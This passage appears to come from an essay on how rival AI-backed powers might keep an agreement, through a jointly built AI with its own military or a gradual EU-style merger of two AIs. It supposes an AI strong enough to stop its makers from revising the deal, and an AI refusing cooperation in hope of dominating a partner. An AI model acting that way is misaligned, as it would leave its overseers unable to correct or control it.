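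A jointly built AI with its own military could reduce the danger by protecting the border. But an AI strong enough to stop either side from breaking the agreement might also be able to stop both from changing it. The parties would have to give the AI a revision procedure in advance, and the stronger party might refuse any procedure that could reduce its share.

Two AIs could also merge gradually. As Forethought notes, the early members of the European Union combined their trade policies, competition rules and, for many of them, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. They remained separate states, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. The AIs could start by sharing functions that each could survive losing. The stronger one might still refuse, because each shared function would make it more dependent on a partner it could otherwise hope to dominate.
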